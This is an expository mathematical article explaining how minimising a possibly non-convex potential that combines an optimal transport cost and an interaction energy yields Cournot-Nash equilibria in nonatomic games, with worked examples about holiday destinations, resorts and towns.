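# Cournot-Nash equilibria and optimal transport: why minimising a non-convex cost still finds equilibria

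## Games with a continuum of players, and the transport problem inside them

In game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only her own action. Some games have so many players, each with so little influence, that it is easier to treat them as a continuum, like the points on a line. Examples include drivers choosing among roads, voters, and small buyers dealing with a few large firms. The others affect each player only through how the population as a whole is spread over the available actions. A Cournot-Nash equilibrium is a state in which almost every player's action is the best for her, given that spread. Such equilibria are hard to find directly because the spread determines what each player wants to do and also results from what they all do.

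Optimal transport studies how to move mass from one arrangement to another at the least total cost. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in the eighteenth century, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in the twentieth. In *Optimal Transport and Cournot-Nash Equilibria*, Blanchet and Carlier (2012) showed that, for a class of games, one can find an equilibrium by minimising a single function of the population's behaviour that includes an optimal transport cost. Often this function is not convex, so it can have several valleys, and moving downhill may not lead to the lowest point. It is then also much less clear how the lowest point relates to the choices of selfish players.

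### Choosing a holiday

Blanchet and Carlier introduce their games with the example of a population choosing where to go on holiday. Each person's type, x, is where she lives within a region. The distribution of types, μ, is given, and μ(A) is the share of the population living in area A. Each person chooses a destination y, her action, from a set Y, which may be the same region, a different one, or a short list of resorts. The action distribution, ν, describes how the population is spread over destinations, and it is not given in advance.

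A person living at x who goes to y pays c(x,y) for the journey. She also pays an amount that depends on where everyone else goes:

V[ν](y) = f(ν(y)) + ∫ k(y,z) dν(z) + v(y).

Here f(ν(y)) is the cost of crowding, which rises with ν(y), the density of visitors at y. It is undefined for a population concentrated at a single point of the beach, because such a population has no density. The integral is the cost of being far from other people, since k(y,z) is smallest when z = y. The term v(y) accounts for geography, such as the distance to the sea. Visitors therefore have to balance avoiding crowds against staying near other people. *Remarks on existence and uniqueness of Cournot-Nash equilibria in the non-potential case* (Blanchet and Carlier, 2018) gives another example of this tension, in which young academics choose between a fashionable research field with many competitors and a novel one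 that is also risky.

The player's individual cost is c(x,y) + V[ν](y). Other people affect it only through ν, so it doesn't matter to her which of them went where. Game theorists call such a game anonymous. The cost is also separable: her type appears only in c, and the behaviour of others only in V. The crowd therefore adds the same amount to the costs of two people on the same beach, however far each has travelled.

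To describe who goes where, one needs more than μ and ν. A coupling γ is a joint distribution of types and actions: γ(A×B) is the share of the population that lives in A and holidays in B. Its marginals are the distributions that remain when one ignores either actions or types, and the marginal on types has to be μ. A Cournot-Nash equilibrium is a coupling γ with that property such that, if ν is its marginal on actions,

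c(x,y) + V[ν](y) = min over z of { c(x,z) + V[ν](z) } for γ-almost every pair (x,y).

"Almost every" means that any exceptions together make up a zero share of the population. Blanchet and Carlier also require the social cost, the sum of all individual costs, to be finite.

The difficulty is that ν both determines people's costs and results from their choices. Suppose homes are spread evenly along a coast road of length one. The travel cost is ½(x − y)², the company term is k(y,z) = (y − z)², the crowding cost equals the density of visitors, and there is no geography term. If everyone expects the others to spread evenly along the road, crowding is the same everywhere, the company term comes to (y − ½)² + 1/12, and a person living at x does best at y = (1 + x)/3. Everyone therefore goes to the middle third of the road, where the density is three instead of the expected one. If people had expected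 this distribution instead, they would all have stopped just outside the middle third. An equilibrium is a ν that people's best responses to it reproduce, and neither of these distributions is one.

### Why one player does not count

A person considering another destination treats ν as fixed. With N people this is an approximation, because her move shifts a share 1/N of the total, but with a continuum of people it is exact. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, explained this by noting that changing a function at a single point leaves its integral unchanged. The argument requires that the set of players have no atoms, meaning that no single player carries a positive share of the total. The condition applies to players, not types, so μ may still have atoms. If a town that is one point on the map holds a third of the population, μ has an atom there, but the town's residents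 are still a continuum and each of them is negligible.

Aumann wanted a model in which perfect competition was literally true. He thought a continuum of traders no stranger than the continuum of particles in fluid mechanics, whose real number is also finite. His theorem concerns the core of a market, the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on by trading among themselves. With a continuum of traders, the core coincides with the set of competitive equilibrium allocations, which is generally not true when the number of traders is finite. Aumann acknowledged that the model does not fit a market in which General Motors is one of the traders. In a companion paper, *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964), he proved that such a market always has a competitive equilibrium even if the traders' preferences are not convex, whereas a finite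 market without convex preferences may have none.

Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended the idea from markets to games. It generalised Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players and showed that, under a restriction on payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Schmeidler described play by a function that assigns an action to each player. Andreu Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) replaced this function with a joint distribution of players' characteristics and actions, which made existence easy to prove. The coupling γ above is this joint distribution.

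Loosely, as Carmona (2005) puts it in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, a distribution gives the fraction of players with a certain characteristic who take a certain action, but not the action of any particular player. Carmona proved that if a game has countably many actions or countably many characteristics, every equilibrium distribution of actions comes from some assignment of actions to individual players. Outside those cases, some games have equilibrium distributions but no equilibrium assignment. Distributions are enough for the questions that follow.

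Blanchet and Carlier say that their method owes a good deal to the theory of mean field games. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, studied very large populations in which each player responds to aggregate information that results from everyone's actions. Caines, Huang and Malhamé independently developed the same kind of model at about the same time. Players in these games typically act over time, while the holiday game is a related static game.

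The other line is the potential game of Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, for finitely many players. Endriss (2024), in *Congestion Games*, defines it as a game with a single function P of everybody's actions, such that whenever one player alone changes her action, her payoff changes by exactly as much as P does. Any actions that maximise P are an equilibrium, because a player who gained by deviating would raise P above its maximum. Many games have no such function. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins agree and the other wins if they differ, the loser always gains 2 by turning her coin over. Four such moves return the coins to where they started, but P would have risen by 8, which is impossible.

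### The transport problem and its prices

Forget the game for a moment and suppose that somebody hands over both μ and ν. The optimal transport problem is to match homes to destinations so that the average journey is as cheap as possible:

W_c(μ,ν) = min over couplings γ of μ and ν of ∫ c(x,y) dγ(x,y).

Take three towns, each with a third of the population, and three resorts, each of which is to receive a third. The journeys cost:

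| | Lake | Coast | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Town B | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Town C | 4 | 5 | 6 |

There are six ways to send each town to a different resort, with total costs of 10, 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14. The cheapest plan sends A to the coast, B to the lake and C to the hills, so W_c = 10/3. A coupling may also split a town between resorts, but it is then an average of the six plans and cannot cost less than the cheapest one. The optimal plan does not use the cheapest single journey, from A to the lake, because B would then have to make a much more expensive trip.

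Checking six plans is easy and checking every plan for thirty towns is hopeless, so it helps to have a certificate that a plan is optimal. Kantorovich's dual problem provides one. Choose a number φ(x) for each type and ψ(y) for each action, subject to

φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ c(x,y) for every x and y,

and make ∫ φ dμ + ∫ ψ dν as large as possible. One can think of a haulier who charges φ(x) for collection and ψ(y) for delivery and may never charge more than the journey costs. Whatever the coupling γ, the haulier's takings equal ∫ (φ + ψ) dγ, which is at most ∫ c dγ. So no choice of prices can bring in more than any plan costs. Kantorovich duality is the theorem that the best prices close the gap and bring in exactly W_c(μ,ν). The optimal φ and ψ are the Kantorovich potentials, and once φ is known one can take ψ(y) to be the smallest value of c(x,y) − φ(x) over all x.

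In the example, we can take φ = (0, 2, 2) for towns A, B and C and ψ = (0, 2, 4) for lake, coast and hills. The sum of a town's price and a destination's price never exceeds the cost in the table, and the six prices add up to 10, which proves that the plan costing 10 is optimal. φ + ψ equals the cost on the three journeys that the plan uses and is less than the cost on the other six.

These prices have a second reading, and it is the one that matters for games. Let every visitor pay a surcharge of 4 − ψ(y) at her resort: 4 at the lake, 2 at the coast and nothing in the hills. Journey and surcharge together now cost:

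| | Lake | Coast | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 5 | **4** | 5 |
| Town B | **6** | 7 | 7 |
| Town C | 8 | 7 | **6** |

Each town chooses for itself the resort that the optimal plan assigns it. If the surcharges equal the crowding costs when each resort has a third of the visitors, the optimal plan is a Cournot-Nash equilibrium. These costs can differ between resorts with equal numbers of visitors if, for example, the lake is small and the hills are large.

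The plan in the example is a transport map, a rule T that sends everyone of type x to the same action T(x). The resulting distribution of actions is the push-forward of μ by T, written T#μ. It gives a set B of actions the share of players whose types T sends into B, so T#μ(B) = μ(T⁻¹(B)). On the coast road, T(x) = (1 + x)/3 pushed the even distribution of homes forward to a distribution of density three on the middle third. A transport map from μ to ν is a T with T#μ = ν, and Monge's original problem was to find one that minimises the total cost. Such a map may not exist. If the whole population lives in one town, and half of it goes to the sea and half to the mountains, no rule that depends on the town alone can describe the split. A coupling can divide players of the same type between several actions, which is why Kantorovich's version always has a solution when the cost is continuous and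 the spaces of types and actions are compact.

### Every equilibrium is an optimal coupling

The surcharges turned an optimal plan into an equilibrium. Blanchet and Carlier start from the converse, which needs almost no assumptions. If γ is an equilibrium of a game with separable costs, and μ and ν are its marginals, then γ is an optimal coupling of μ and ν for the cost c.

To prove it, let φ(x) be the lowest individual cost that a player of type x can reach, given ν. Then c(x,y) + V[ν](y) ≥ φ(x) for all types and actions, with equality for γ-almost every pair, since in equilibrium people choose what is cheapest for them. (If V uses a density, the inequality may fail on a negligible set of actions, which does no harm.) Now let η be any other coupling of the same μ and ν. Integrating the inequality gives

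∫ c dη ≥ ∫ ( φ(x) − V[ν](y) ) dη = ∫ φ dμ − ∫ V[ν] dν = ∫ c dγ.

The first equality holds because η has marginals μ and ν. The second holds because γ has the same marginals and the inequality is an equality for γ. So the transport cost of γ is no greater than that of η, which completes the proof. The proof also shows that φ is a Kantorovich potential and that −V[ν] equals its partner ψ at ν-almost every destination. In equilibrium, the congestion and interaction costs therefore act as the prices in the transport problem.

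We can see the same thing with two holidaymakers. If they swap destinations, every resort is exactly as full as before. If the swap would reduce the total cost of their two journeys, it would therefore also reduce the sum of their individual costs. At least one of them would then have been better off at the other's destination, which she was free to choose.

V can be any rule that turns ν into a cost for each action, but the argument depends heavily on separability. If some people minded crowds more than others, a swap could change the total discomfort without changing how full any resort was. γ would still be optimal for the full individual cost, but that cost depends on the unknown ν, so the transport problem would change with every guess at ν. Blanchet and Carlier think separability is probably a necessary limitation of their approach. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026)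 studies a non-separable model with finitely many strategies, but it uses transport to describe the socially best assignment of people for given total flows.

The converse of the lemma is false. If the surcharges are removed from the three resorts, so that V is zero, everyone in all three towns prefers the lake. The plan with a third at each resort is still an optimal coupling of its own marginals, but it is not an equilibrium. The lemma does narrow the search for equilibria, because one need only search among action distributions ν, rather than all couplings, and solve a transport problem for each candidate.

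### When people of one type act alike

An equilibrium is pure if it comes from a transport map, so that players of the same type all take the same action. By the lemma, purity is a question about optimal transport alone. If, for every ν, all optimal couplings of μ and ν come from maps, then every equilibrium is pure.

The twist condition, which economists call the generalised Spence-Mirrlees condition, ensures this. It requires that for each type x, different actions y give different values of ∇ₓc(x,y), the gradient of the travel cost with respect to the player's own type. One could then tell where a person was going from how her travel cost would change if she moved house slightly. Blanchet and Carlier also assume that types fill a connected region of ordinary space, c is smooth enough in x, and μ has a density.

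On the pairs matched by an optimal coupling, φ(x) + ψ(y) = c(x,y), and on all other pairs φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ c(x,y). So for each matched pair (x,y), c(x′,y) − φ(x′) is smallest at x′ = x. Its gradient must vanish there, which gives ∇φ(x) = ∇ₓc(x,y). Since ∇φ(x) does not depend on y, the twist condition allows only one y to satisfy this equation, and that y is T(x). The function φ may have no gradient at some points, but these points form a set of zero volume, and μ gives such a set no weight.

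With c(x,y) = ½|x − y|², the gradient is x − y, which differs for different y, and the equation reads T(x) = x − ∇φ(x). Any smooth, strictly convex function of x − y also works. On a line, as Blanchet and Carlier note in their later paper, the condition roughly amounts to the mixed derivative of c having a constant sign, which is the single-crossing condition from economics. Distance on a line, |x − y|, fails it because the derivative is −1 for everyone travelling to the right, wherever they are going. If people at 0 and 1 travel to 2 and 3, the journeys 0→2 and 1→3 add up to 4, and so do 0→3 and 1→2, so residents of the same place can split between the two destinations without changing the total. It also matters that μ has a density, because a town that holds a third of the population at a single point may have to split, whatever the travel cost.

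Under these conditions the optimal coupling is also unique for each action distribution ν, so ν determines the whole equilibrium.

Blanchet and Carlier look for ν by minimisation. Suppose there is an interaction energy E, a function of the action distribution whose first variation is V: when a little mass moves from some actions to others, V gives the rate at which E changes. They then minimise the potential

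J(ν) = W_c(μ,ν) + E(ν)

and couple the ν they find optimally with μ. Nobody in the game is trying to make J small, and J is not the social cost, so there is no obvious reason why this should produce an equilibrium, let alone all of them. Machado, Mazanti and Pfeiffer (2025), in *From Nash to Cournot–Nash equilibria via Γ-convergence*, proved that the equilibria are exactly the critical points of a version of J defined on couplings, and a function with several valleys has critical points besides its lowest one. For any particular game, then, there are two things to ask. Is every minimiser of J an equilibrium? And is every equilibrium a minimiser of J?

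## Why a minimiser is an equilibrium even without convexity

Every minimiser of J is an equilibrium under fairly mild conditions, even if J is not convex. The argument requires an interaction energy E whose first variation is V, and J must change at a definite rate when a small share of the players move.

### Building the interaction energy

To differentiate a function of ν, take another action distribution ρ and let a small share ε of the population behave according to ρ. The population's behaviour is then the mixture (1 − ε)ν + ερ. Blanchet and Carlier call V[ν] the first variation of E at ν if

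lim as ε → 0⁺ of ( E((1 − ε)ν + ερ) − E(ν) ) / ε = ∫ V[ν] d(ρ − ν)

for every ρ in the domain of E, which has to be a convex set. If ρ differs from ν only because a share h of the players has moved from y to z, the right-hand side is h(V[ν](z) − V[ν](y)). Adding a constant to V[ν] leaves it unchanged, because ρ and ν have the same total mass, so the first variation is unique only up to a constant. This does no harm in a game, since a charge that is the same for every action changes nobody's choice.

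In the holiday game, E has one part for each kind of cost. Crowding contributes ∫ F(ν(y)) dy, where F(s) = ∫₀ˢ f(r) dr. A little extra density at y raises F there at the rate f(ν(y)), which is the crowding cost at y. Geography contributes ∫ v dν. For the company term, suppose that k is symmetric, k(y,z) = k(z,y), as it is whenever k depends only on the distance between y and z. Its energy is

½ ∬ k(y,z) dν(y) dν(z).

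The factor of 1/2 is needed because the double integral counts each pair of players twice, once in each order. Without it, the first variation would be 2∫ k(y,z) dν(z), twice a player's actual interaction cost. For costs that arise among m + 1 players at a time, Blanchet and Carlier use the factor 1/(m + 1). If k is not symmetric, the first variation contains the average of k(y,z) and k(z,y) instead of the players' actual cost k(y,z), so such games need other methods.

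The construction also shows why J is not the social cost. The players' total cost from being apart is ∬ k dν dν, twice the corresponding term in E, and their total cost from crowding is ∫ f(ν(y)) ν(y) dy rather than ∫ F(ν(y)) dy.

On the coast road from the previous section, with f(s) = s and k(y,z) = (y − z)², the energy is

E(ν) = ½ ∫ ν(y)² dy + Var(ν),

where Var(ν) is the variance of people's destinations.

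### Where non-convexity can come from

The transport part of J is convex in the ordinary sense, whatever the travel cost. Take two action distributions ν₀ and ν₁, with optimal couplings γ₀ and γ₁. The mixture (1 − t)γ₀ + tγ₁ couples μ with (1 − t)ν₀ + tν₁, and its cost is (1 − t)W_c(μ,ν₀) + tW_c(μ,ν₁). The optimal coupling of μ with (1 − t)ν₀ + tν₁ costs no more than this, so W_c(μ,ν) is convex in ν. *Models and applications of Optimal Transport in Economics, Traffic and Urban Planning* (2010) derives the same fact from duality. For fixed prices φ and ψ, the haulier's takings ∫ φ dμ + ∫ ψ dν are a linear function of ν plus a constant. W_c(μ,ν) is the largest of these takings, and a maximum of such functions is convex.

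Any non-convexity in J therefore comes from E. The crowding part of E is also convex, because f is non-decreasing and F therefore curves upwards, but the term for people's liking for company is not. The variance is zero if everyone is at 0 or everyone is at 1, but ¼ if half the population is at each end, so the company term is higher for this mixture than for either concentrated population. With the coast road's numbers, crowding outweighs this effect and E is convex. If company mattered more than six times as much, E would no longer be convex.

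### From the minimum of J to the players' choices

Blanchet and Carlier's proof begins by finding the rate at which W_c changes. Let φ and ψ be Kantorovich potentials for μ and ν, and write ν_ε for the mixture (1 − ε)ν + ερ. The constraint φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ c(x,y) does not mention ν, so the same prices are still allowed when the action distribution is ν_ε, though they may not be the best ones. Hence

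W_c(μ,ν_ε) ≥ ∫ φ dμ + ∫ ψ dν_ε = W_c(μ,ν) + ε ∫ ψ d(ρ − ν).

Now reverse the roles. If φ_ε and ψ_ε are the best prices for ν_ε, they are allowed for ν, which gives

W_c(μ,ν_ε) ≤ W_c(μ,ν) + ε ∫ ψ_ε d(ρ − ν).

So the rate of change lies between ∫ ψ d(ρ − ν) and ∫ ψ_ε d(ρ − ν). As ε shrinks, a subsequence of the prices ψ_ε converges uniformly to a price that is optimal for ν. If the potentials for μ and ν are unique up to a constant, that limit must be ψ, and the two bounds agree in the limit. The first variation of W_c(μ,·) is then ψ. More generally, as *{ Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein } Gradient Flows* (2016) explains, one can differentiate a maximum of this kind by holding the optimal prices fixed, if the optimal choice is unique.

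Suppose next that ν minimises J. No mixture with another distribution can lower J, so its rate of change is non-negative in every direction:

∫ (ψ + V[ν]) dρ ≥ ∫ (ψ + V[ν]) dν for every ρ in the domain.

Since ρ is arbitrary, one can concentrate it around the actions where ψ + V[ν] is smallest. The inequality can then hold only if ν, too, sits entirely on such actions. In other words, there is a constant M such that

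ψ(y) + V[ν](y) = M for ν-almost every y, and ψ(y) + V[ν](y) ≥ M for almost every y in Y.

It remains to bring the players back in. Let γ be an optimal coupling of μ and ν. A player of type x who considers an action z would pay

c(x,z) + V[ν](z) ≥ φ(x) + ψ(z) + V[ν](z) ≥ φ(x) + M.

The first inequality is the constraint on the prices, and the second is the condition just derived. Both are equalities for the action that γ assigns to her, because φ + ψ = c on the pairs that an optimal coupling matches. That action therefore gives her the lowest possible cost, φ(x) + M, so γ is a Cournot-Nash equilibrium.

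The same condition gives the equilibrium on the coast road. Let S(y) be the home of the person who holidays at y. Homes are spread evenly and the optimal plan keeps people in order, so S(y) is also the share of people who stop before y, and S′ = ν. With travel cost ½(x − y)², the price satisfies ψ′(y) = y − S(y). If the population is symmetric about the middle of the road, the derivative of V[ν] is ν′(y) + 2(y − ½). Setting the derivative of ψ + V[ν] to zero gives

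S″(y) = S(y) − 3y + 1, with S(0) = 0 and S(1) = 1.

The solution is S(y) = 3y − 1 − sinh(y − ½)/sinh(½), and so

ν(y) = 3 − cosh(y − ½)/sinh(½).

The density is about 1.08 in the middle of the road and 0.84 at the ends. We can check that this is an equilibrium by differentiating the individual cost of a player living at x with respect to her destination y. The derivative is S(y) − x, which is negative before her assigned destination and positive beyond it, so her assigned destination minimises her cost.

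### When the transport cost has a derivative

Proving that the potentials are unique takes the most care. Blanchet and Carlier assume that the types fill a bounded, connected region of ordinary space whose boundary has zero volume. They also assume that μ has the same negligible sets as volume, so that no part of the region is uninhabited and no single point holds a positive share of the population, and that c is differentiable in x with a bounded gradient. As in the argument for purity, an optimal coupling fixes the gradient of φ wherever φ has one. This determines φ up to a single constant because the region is connected. If the types filled separate regions, the gradient would leave a separate constant undetermined on each.

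The example of three towns and three resorts shows what happens without uniqueness. If a few places move from the hills to the lake, the cheapest adjustment is to send residents of town C to the lake at a cost of 4 instead of 6, which saves 2 per person. If a few places move from the lake to the hills, the cheapest adjustment is to send residents of town B to the hills at a cost of 7 instead of 2, which adds 5 per person. Because these two rates differ, W_c has a kink at this distribution. Correspondingly, if the price ψ is 0 at the lake, it can be anything from 2 to 5 in the hills.

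This kink comes from a coincidence in the numbers. Staudt, Hundrieser and Munk (2022), in *On the Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials*, recall that with finitely many types and actions, the potentials are unique whenever no proper subset of the types has the same mass as a proper subset of the actions. Here every town exactly fills a resort. If the lake took 30 per cent of the visitors and the other two resorts 35 per cent each, the kink would disappear. They extend this result to continuous populations. For example, if people live and holiday on two separate stretches of road, a differentiable cost gives unique potentials as long as the share who live on a stretch differs from the share who holiday there. They conclude that gaps destroy uniqueness only in exceptional, symmetric cases.

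The population need not fill an area either; everyone could live along one winding road in the plane. Ford (2026), in *Quantitative Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials*, proved uniqueness when any two points in the support of one distribution can be joined by a curve of finite length inside that support, the other distribution has bounded support, and c is continuously differentiable and satisfies a mild integrability condition. The result covers the cost |x − y|ᵖ for every p > 1, but not distance itself (p = 1).

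With finitely many types and actions, the proof does not need uniqueness. *Computation of Cournot-Nash equilibria by entropic regularization* (Blanchet, Carlier and Nenna, 2018) treats W_c as a convex function that may have kinks and uses its subgradients, the slopes of the planes that touch its graph from below. These slopes are the possible prices ψ. If E is smooth and ν minimises W_c + E, then −V[ν] must be one of these prices, and the rest of the proof works with ψ = −V[ν]. The resort surcharges of 4, 2 and 0 correspond to the prices (0, 2, 4). Surcharges of 5, 3 and 0 correspond to (0, 2, 5), which are also optimal prices, so the same plan is an equilibrium for both sets of surcharges and for a range of others.

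### One player's deviation tests only the slope

Nothing in the proof used the shape of J away from its minimum. The reason is easiest to see if there are finitely many actions and everyone has the same type, a case that the economist William Sandholm studied and for which Graber (2024), in *Remarks on potential mean field games*, gives a proof of a few lines. Let aⱼ be the share of players who choose action j, let fⱼ(a) be the cost of that action, and suppose that the costs are the partial derivatives of a function P(a). If a small share h of players switches from j to i, P changes by

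h( fᵢ(a) − fⱼ(a) ) + terms smaller than h.

If a minimises P and some players use j, the change cannot be negative for small h. Dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives fᵢ(a) ≥ fⱼ(a), so nobody using j would gain by switching to i.

The curvature of P affects only terms of smaller order than h, and these don't matter to a single player, whose move leaves the crowd unchanged. She compares two costs, and their difference is a slope of P. At a minimiser, P does not slope down in any permitted direction, even if it is not convex, so a minimiser is an equilibrium. The same condition also holds at other local minima and may hold at a local maximum, so there can be equilibria that do not minimise P. Convexity matters only for the converse, that critical points are minimisers. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so a point from which no direction slopes down is its lowest.

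When players have different types, the same reasoning works best on couplings. Machado and colleagues replace J(ν) by

J(γ) = ∫ c dγ + E(ν), where ν is the marginal of γ on actions,

and allow every γ whose marginal on types is μ. Minimising over all couplings of μ with a fixed ν gives back W_c(μ,ν) + E(ν), so the two versions have the same lowest value. The advantage is that ∫ c dγ is linear in γ. Its derivative is simply c, and the proof no longer needs potentials, their uniqueness or a connected region of types. The first variation of J at γ is c(x,y) + V[ν](y), which is the individual cost.

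They call γ a critical point if

∫ (c + V[ν]) dγ′ ≥ ∫ (c + V[ν]) dγ

for every other admissible coupling γ′. V[ν] is the same on both sides: the inequality compares what players would pay in total if they changed their actions while the crowd's effect on each action stayed fixed. Suppose that γ is critical but a positive share of the players could do better. Reassign each of them to an action that is best for her type, and leave everyone else alone. The result is an admissible coupling with a smaller integral, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if almost every player already has her cheapest action, no reassignment can lower the integral, so γ is critical.

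Their theorem is that γ is an equilibrium of finite social cost exactly when it is a critical point of J and ν is a distribution of finite social cost. The condition on ν means that, given ν, almost every type x has some action that costs at most κ(x), for a function κ with a finite average over the population. It excludes equilibria in which a positive share of the players incur an infinite cost and have no better action.

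Types and actions can belong to complete separable metric spaces that need not be compact. Both c and E must be non-negative and lower semicontinuous. For the cost c, this means that it may jump down at a point but not up. It may also be infinite, which makes some actions unavailable to some types. The first variation of E must be lower semicontinuous with compact sublevel sets, so that the actions costing at most a given amount form a compact set. This guarantees that every type has a best action and that one can choose such actions measurably when reassigning players.

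These assumptions on the types and on c are weaker than Blanchet and Carlier's, but they do not cover every case of crowding. The cost f(ν(y)) jumps wherever the density ν jumps, and it may jump in the wrong direction. Blanchet and Carlier avoid this problem by working with densities and ignoring negligible sets of actions.

### Existence, with crowding included

A function may have no minimiser, even if it never falls below some value. Blanchet and Carlier prove that J has one when the spaces of types and actions are compact, c and k are continuous, k is symmetric, and f is continuous, non-decreasing and satisfies

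a(s^α − 1) ≤ f(s) ≤ b(s^α + 1)

for some positive numbers a, b and α. The cost of crowding then grows like a power of the density.

Let νₙ be a sequence of distributions along which J approaches its lowest possible value. The terms involving c and k stay bounded, so the crowding energy does too. The lower estimate on f then bounds ∫ νₙᵖ dy, where p = α + 1, which prevents the population from piling up at a point. On the coast road, p = 2, and if ∫ νₙ² dy ≤ C, a stretch of length ℓ holds at most a share √(Cℓ) of the people. A standard compactness theorem then gives a weakly convergent subsequence, meaning that the share of people in each region approaches the share under some limit distribution ν, which also has a density.

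It remains to show that J is lower semicontinuous, meaning that J(ν) is at most the limit of J(νₙ). The company term converges because k is continuous. W_c is a maximum of functions that are continuous in ν, so it can drop in the limit but cannot jump up. The same is true of the crowding term because F is convex. Suppose, for example, that the road is divided into equal stripes and people occupy every other one, with density 2 on the occupied stripes and 0 on the rest. As the stripes get narrower, these populations converge weakly to an even spread of density 1. The crowding energy ½∫ νₙ² dy is 1 for every n but ½ at the limit.

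So existence uses some convexity, but only that of F. If people preferred denser places, F would be concave and the stripes would have lower energy than their limit. A minimising sequence might then break up into finer and finer stripes without reaching a minimum.

The stripes also show why the usual existence theorems do not apply. In their later paper, Blanchet and Carlier give a proof, essentially due to Mas-Colell, that maps each coupling to the set of couplings in which everyone responds optimally to it. Ky Fan's fixed-point theorem then gives a coupling that belongs to its own set of responses, and this coupling is an equilibrium. The proof doesn't need separable costs or an energy, but it does require the costs of all actions to converge uniformly when action distributions converge weakly. For the stripes, the crowding cost alternates between 0 and 2 however narrow they become, while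 the limit has a crowding cost of 1 everywhere. Blanchet and Carlier knew of no extension of the theorem to costs that depend on the density at a point. The problem does not arise with finitely many actions, because the crowding cost of each action is then a continuous function of the share who choose it.

The fixed-point argument gives no description of the equilibrium either, whereas the first-order condition does. At a minimiser, wherever people go,

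f(ν(y)) = M − ψ(y) − ∫ k(y,z) dν(z).

The right-hand side is bounded above, so the density is too. If f(s) = s^α, the density is the right-hand side raised to the power 1/α where that side is positive, and zero elsewhere. If f(s) = log s, an empty beach would have a crowding cost of minus infinity, and Blanchet and Carlier show that the minimiser has a continuous density bounded below by a positive number.

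### An infinite cost that breaks the link

The argument about slopes assumes that J has a slope in the direction in which a player wants to move. Machado and colleagues give a game with two actions, 0 and 1, in which this fails. There is no travel cost, and the energy is ∬ H dν dν with a symmetric H. They leave out the factor one half, so a player pays 2∫ H(y,z) dν(z). The values are

H(0,0) = 0, H(0,1) = H(1,0) = −1, H(1,1) = M.

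Players benefit from meeting someone who chose the other action, and two players who both chose action 1 harm each other. If s is the share on action 1, the energy is

−2s(1 − s) + Ms² = −2s + (2 + M)s².

For finite positive M this is smallest at s = 1/(2 + M). An equilibrium gives the same share. Action 0 costs −2s and action 1 costs −2(1 − s) + 2Ms, and these are equal exactly when s = 1/(2 + M). As M grows, the cost of action 1 breaks down as follows:

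| M | Share on action 1 | From meeting players on 0 | From meeting players on 1 | Cost of action 1 | Cost of action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1/10 | −1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 98 | 1/100 | −1.98 | 1.96 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Infinite | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

As M grows, fewer players choose action 1, but the harm they do one another approaches 2. It equals 2M/(2 + M), and it almost cancels the benefit of meeting players on action 0. When M is infinite, any positive share on action 1 makes the energy infinite, so the only minimiser has everybody on action 0. This is not an equilibrium, because a single player who switched would meet nobody on action 1 and would have a cost of −2 instead of 0. In any other distribution, the players on action 1 would have an infinite cost and would rather switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

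J becomes infinite as soon as any positive share of players moves to action 1, so it has no finite slope in that direction. A single player considering the move has zero share and is unaffected by this. For finite M, J has a finite slope equal to the difference between the two costs.

A minimiser can still be an equilibrium when the interaction cost takes infinite values. Machado and colleagues study energies made up of an individual cost L(y) and a pairwise cost H that may be infinite. They prove that every minimiser is an equilibrium if one can approximate each action by distributions of players with finite energy. The average cost under these distributions must approach the cost of the action itself, and their interaction energies must satisfy a bound in terms of L. The repulsion H(y,z) = |y − z|^(−α) in d-dimensional space, with 0 < α < d, is infinite between two players at the same point.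 But a small group can spread over a tiny ball around the point at finite energy, and if costs vary continuously there, each member's cost is close to that of a single player at the centre.

The players need enough room to spread out. If they were confined to a smooth curve and the repulsion had α = 2, every distribution would have infinite energy and there would be nothing to minimise. The players also have no room to spread out in the game with two actions, because no other action is close to action 1.

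## Two towns: a game solved by hand, with equilibria that are not minimisers

If there are only two actions, the action distribution comes down to a single number, and J is a curve that one can draw. Suppose homes are spread evenly along a road of length one, with a town at each end, at 0 and at 1. Everyone has to choose a town to work in. A person living at x pays the distance she travels, |x − y|, and she likes company: a town's cost falls by g times the share of the population that chooses it. If p is the share in town 1, her individual cost is

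x − g(1 − p) in town 0, and 1 − x − gp in town 1.

Distance on a line does not always satisfy the twist condition, but it does here because everyone lives between the two towns. A small move to the right takes a person farther from town 0 and closer to town 1. Every equilibrium is therefore pure, and p determines it.

### The potential as a curve in p

For a given p, the cheapest plan sends the people living to the right of 1 − p to town 1 and everyone else to town 0. The transport cost is

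W(p) = ∫₀^(1−p) x dx + ∫_(1−p)^1 (1 − x) dx = ½(1 − p)² + ½p² = p² − p + ½.

For the company term, k(y,z) is −g if y and z are the same town and 0 otherwise. Two people drawn at random are in the same town with probability p² + (1 − p)², so with the usual factor of one half,

E(p) = −(g/2)( p² + (1 − p)² ) = −g(p² − p + ½).

Adding the two gives

J(p) = (1 − g)(p² − p + ½).

The slope of this curve, J′(p) = (1 − g)(2p − 1), is the cost of town 1 minus the cost of town 0 for the person at the boundary, who lives at 1 − p. Her costs are p − gp in town 1 and (1 − p) − g(1 − p) in town 0. If both towns are occupied, p is an equilibrium when she is indifferent, so that J′(p) = 0. If everyone is in town 0, equilibrium requires J′(0) ≥ 0, and if everyone is in town 1, it requires J′(1) ≤ 0.

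When g is between 0 and 1, E is concave, with second derivative −2g, but the transport cost has second derivative 2. Their sum J is therefore convex, and the only equilibrium is the even split, p = ½. Blanchet and Carlier assume that E is convex in their first theorem on when equilibria and minimisers coincide. In this game E is not convex for any positive g, but equilibria and minimisers still coincide as long as g < 1, because the argument about tangents requires only that J be convex.

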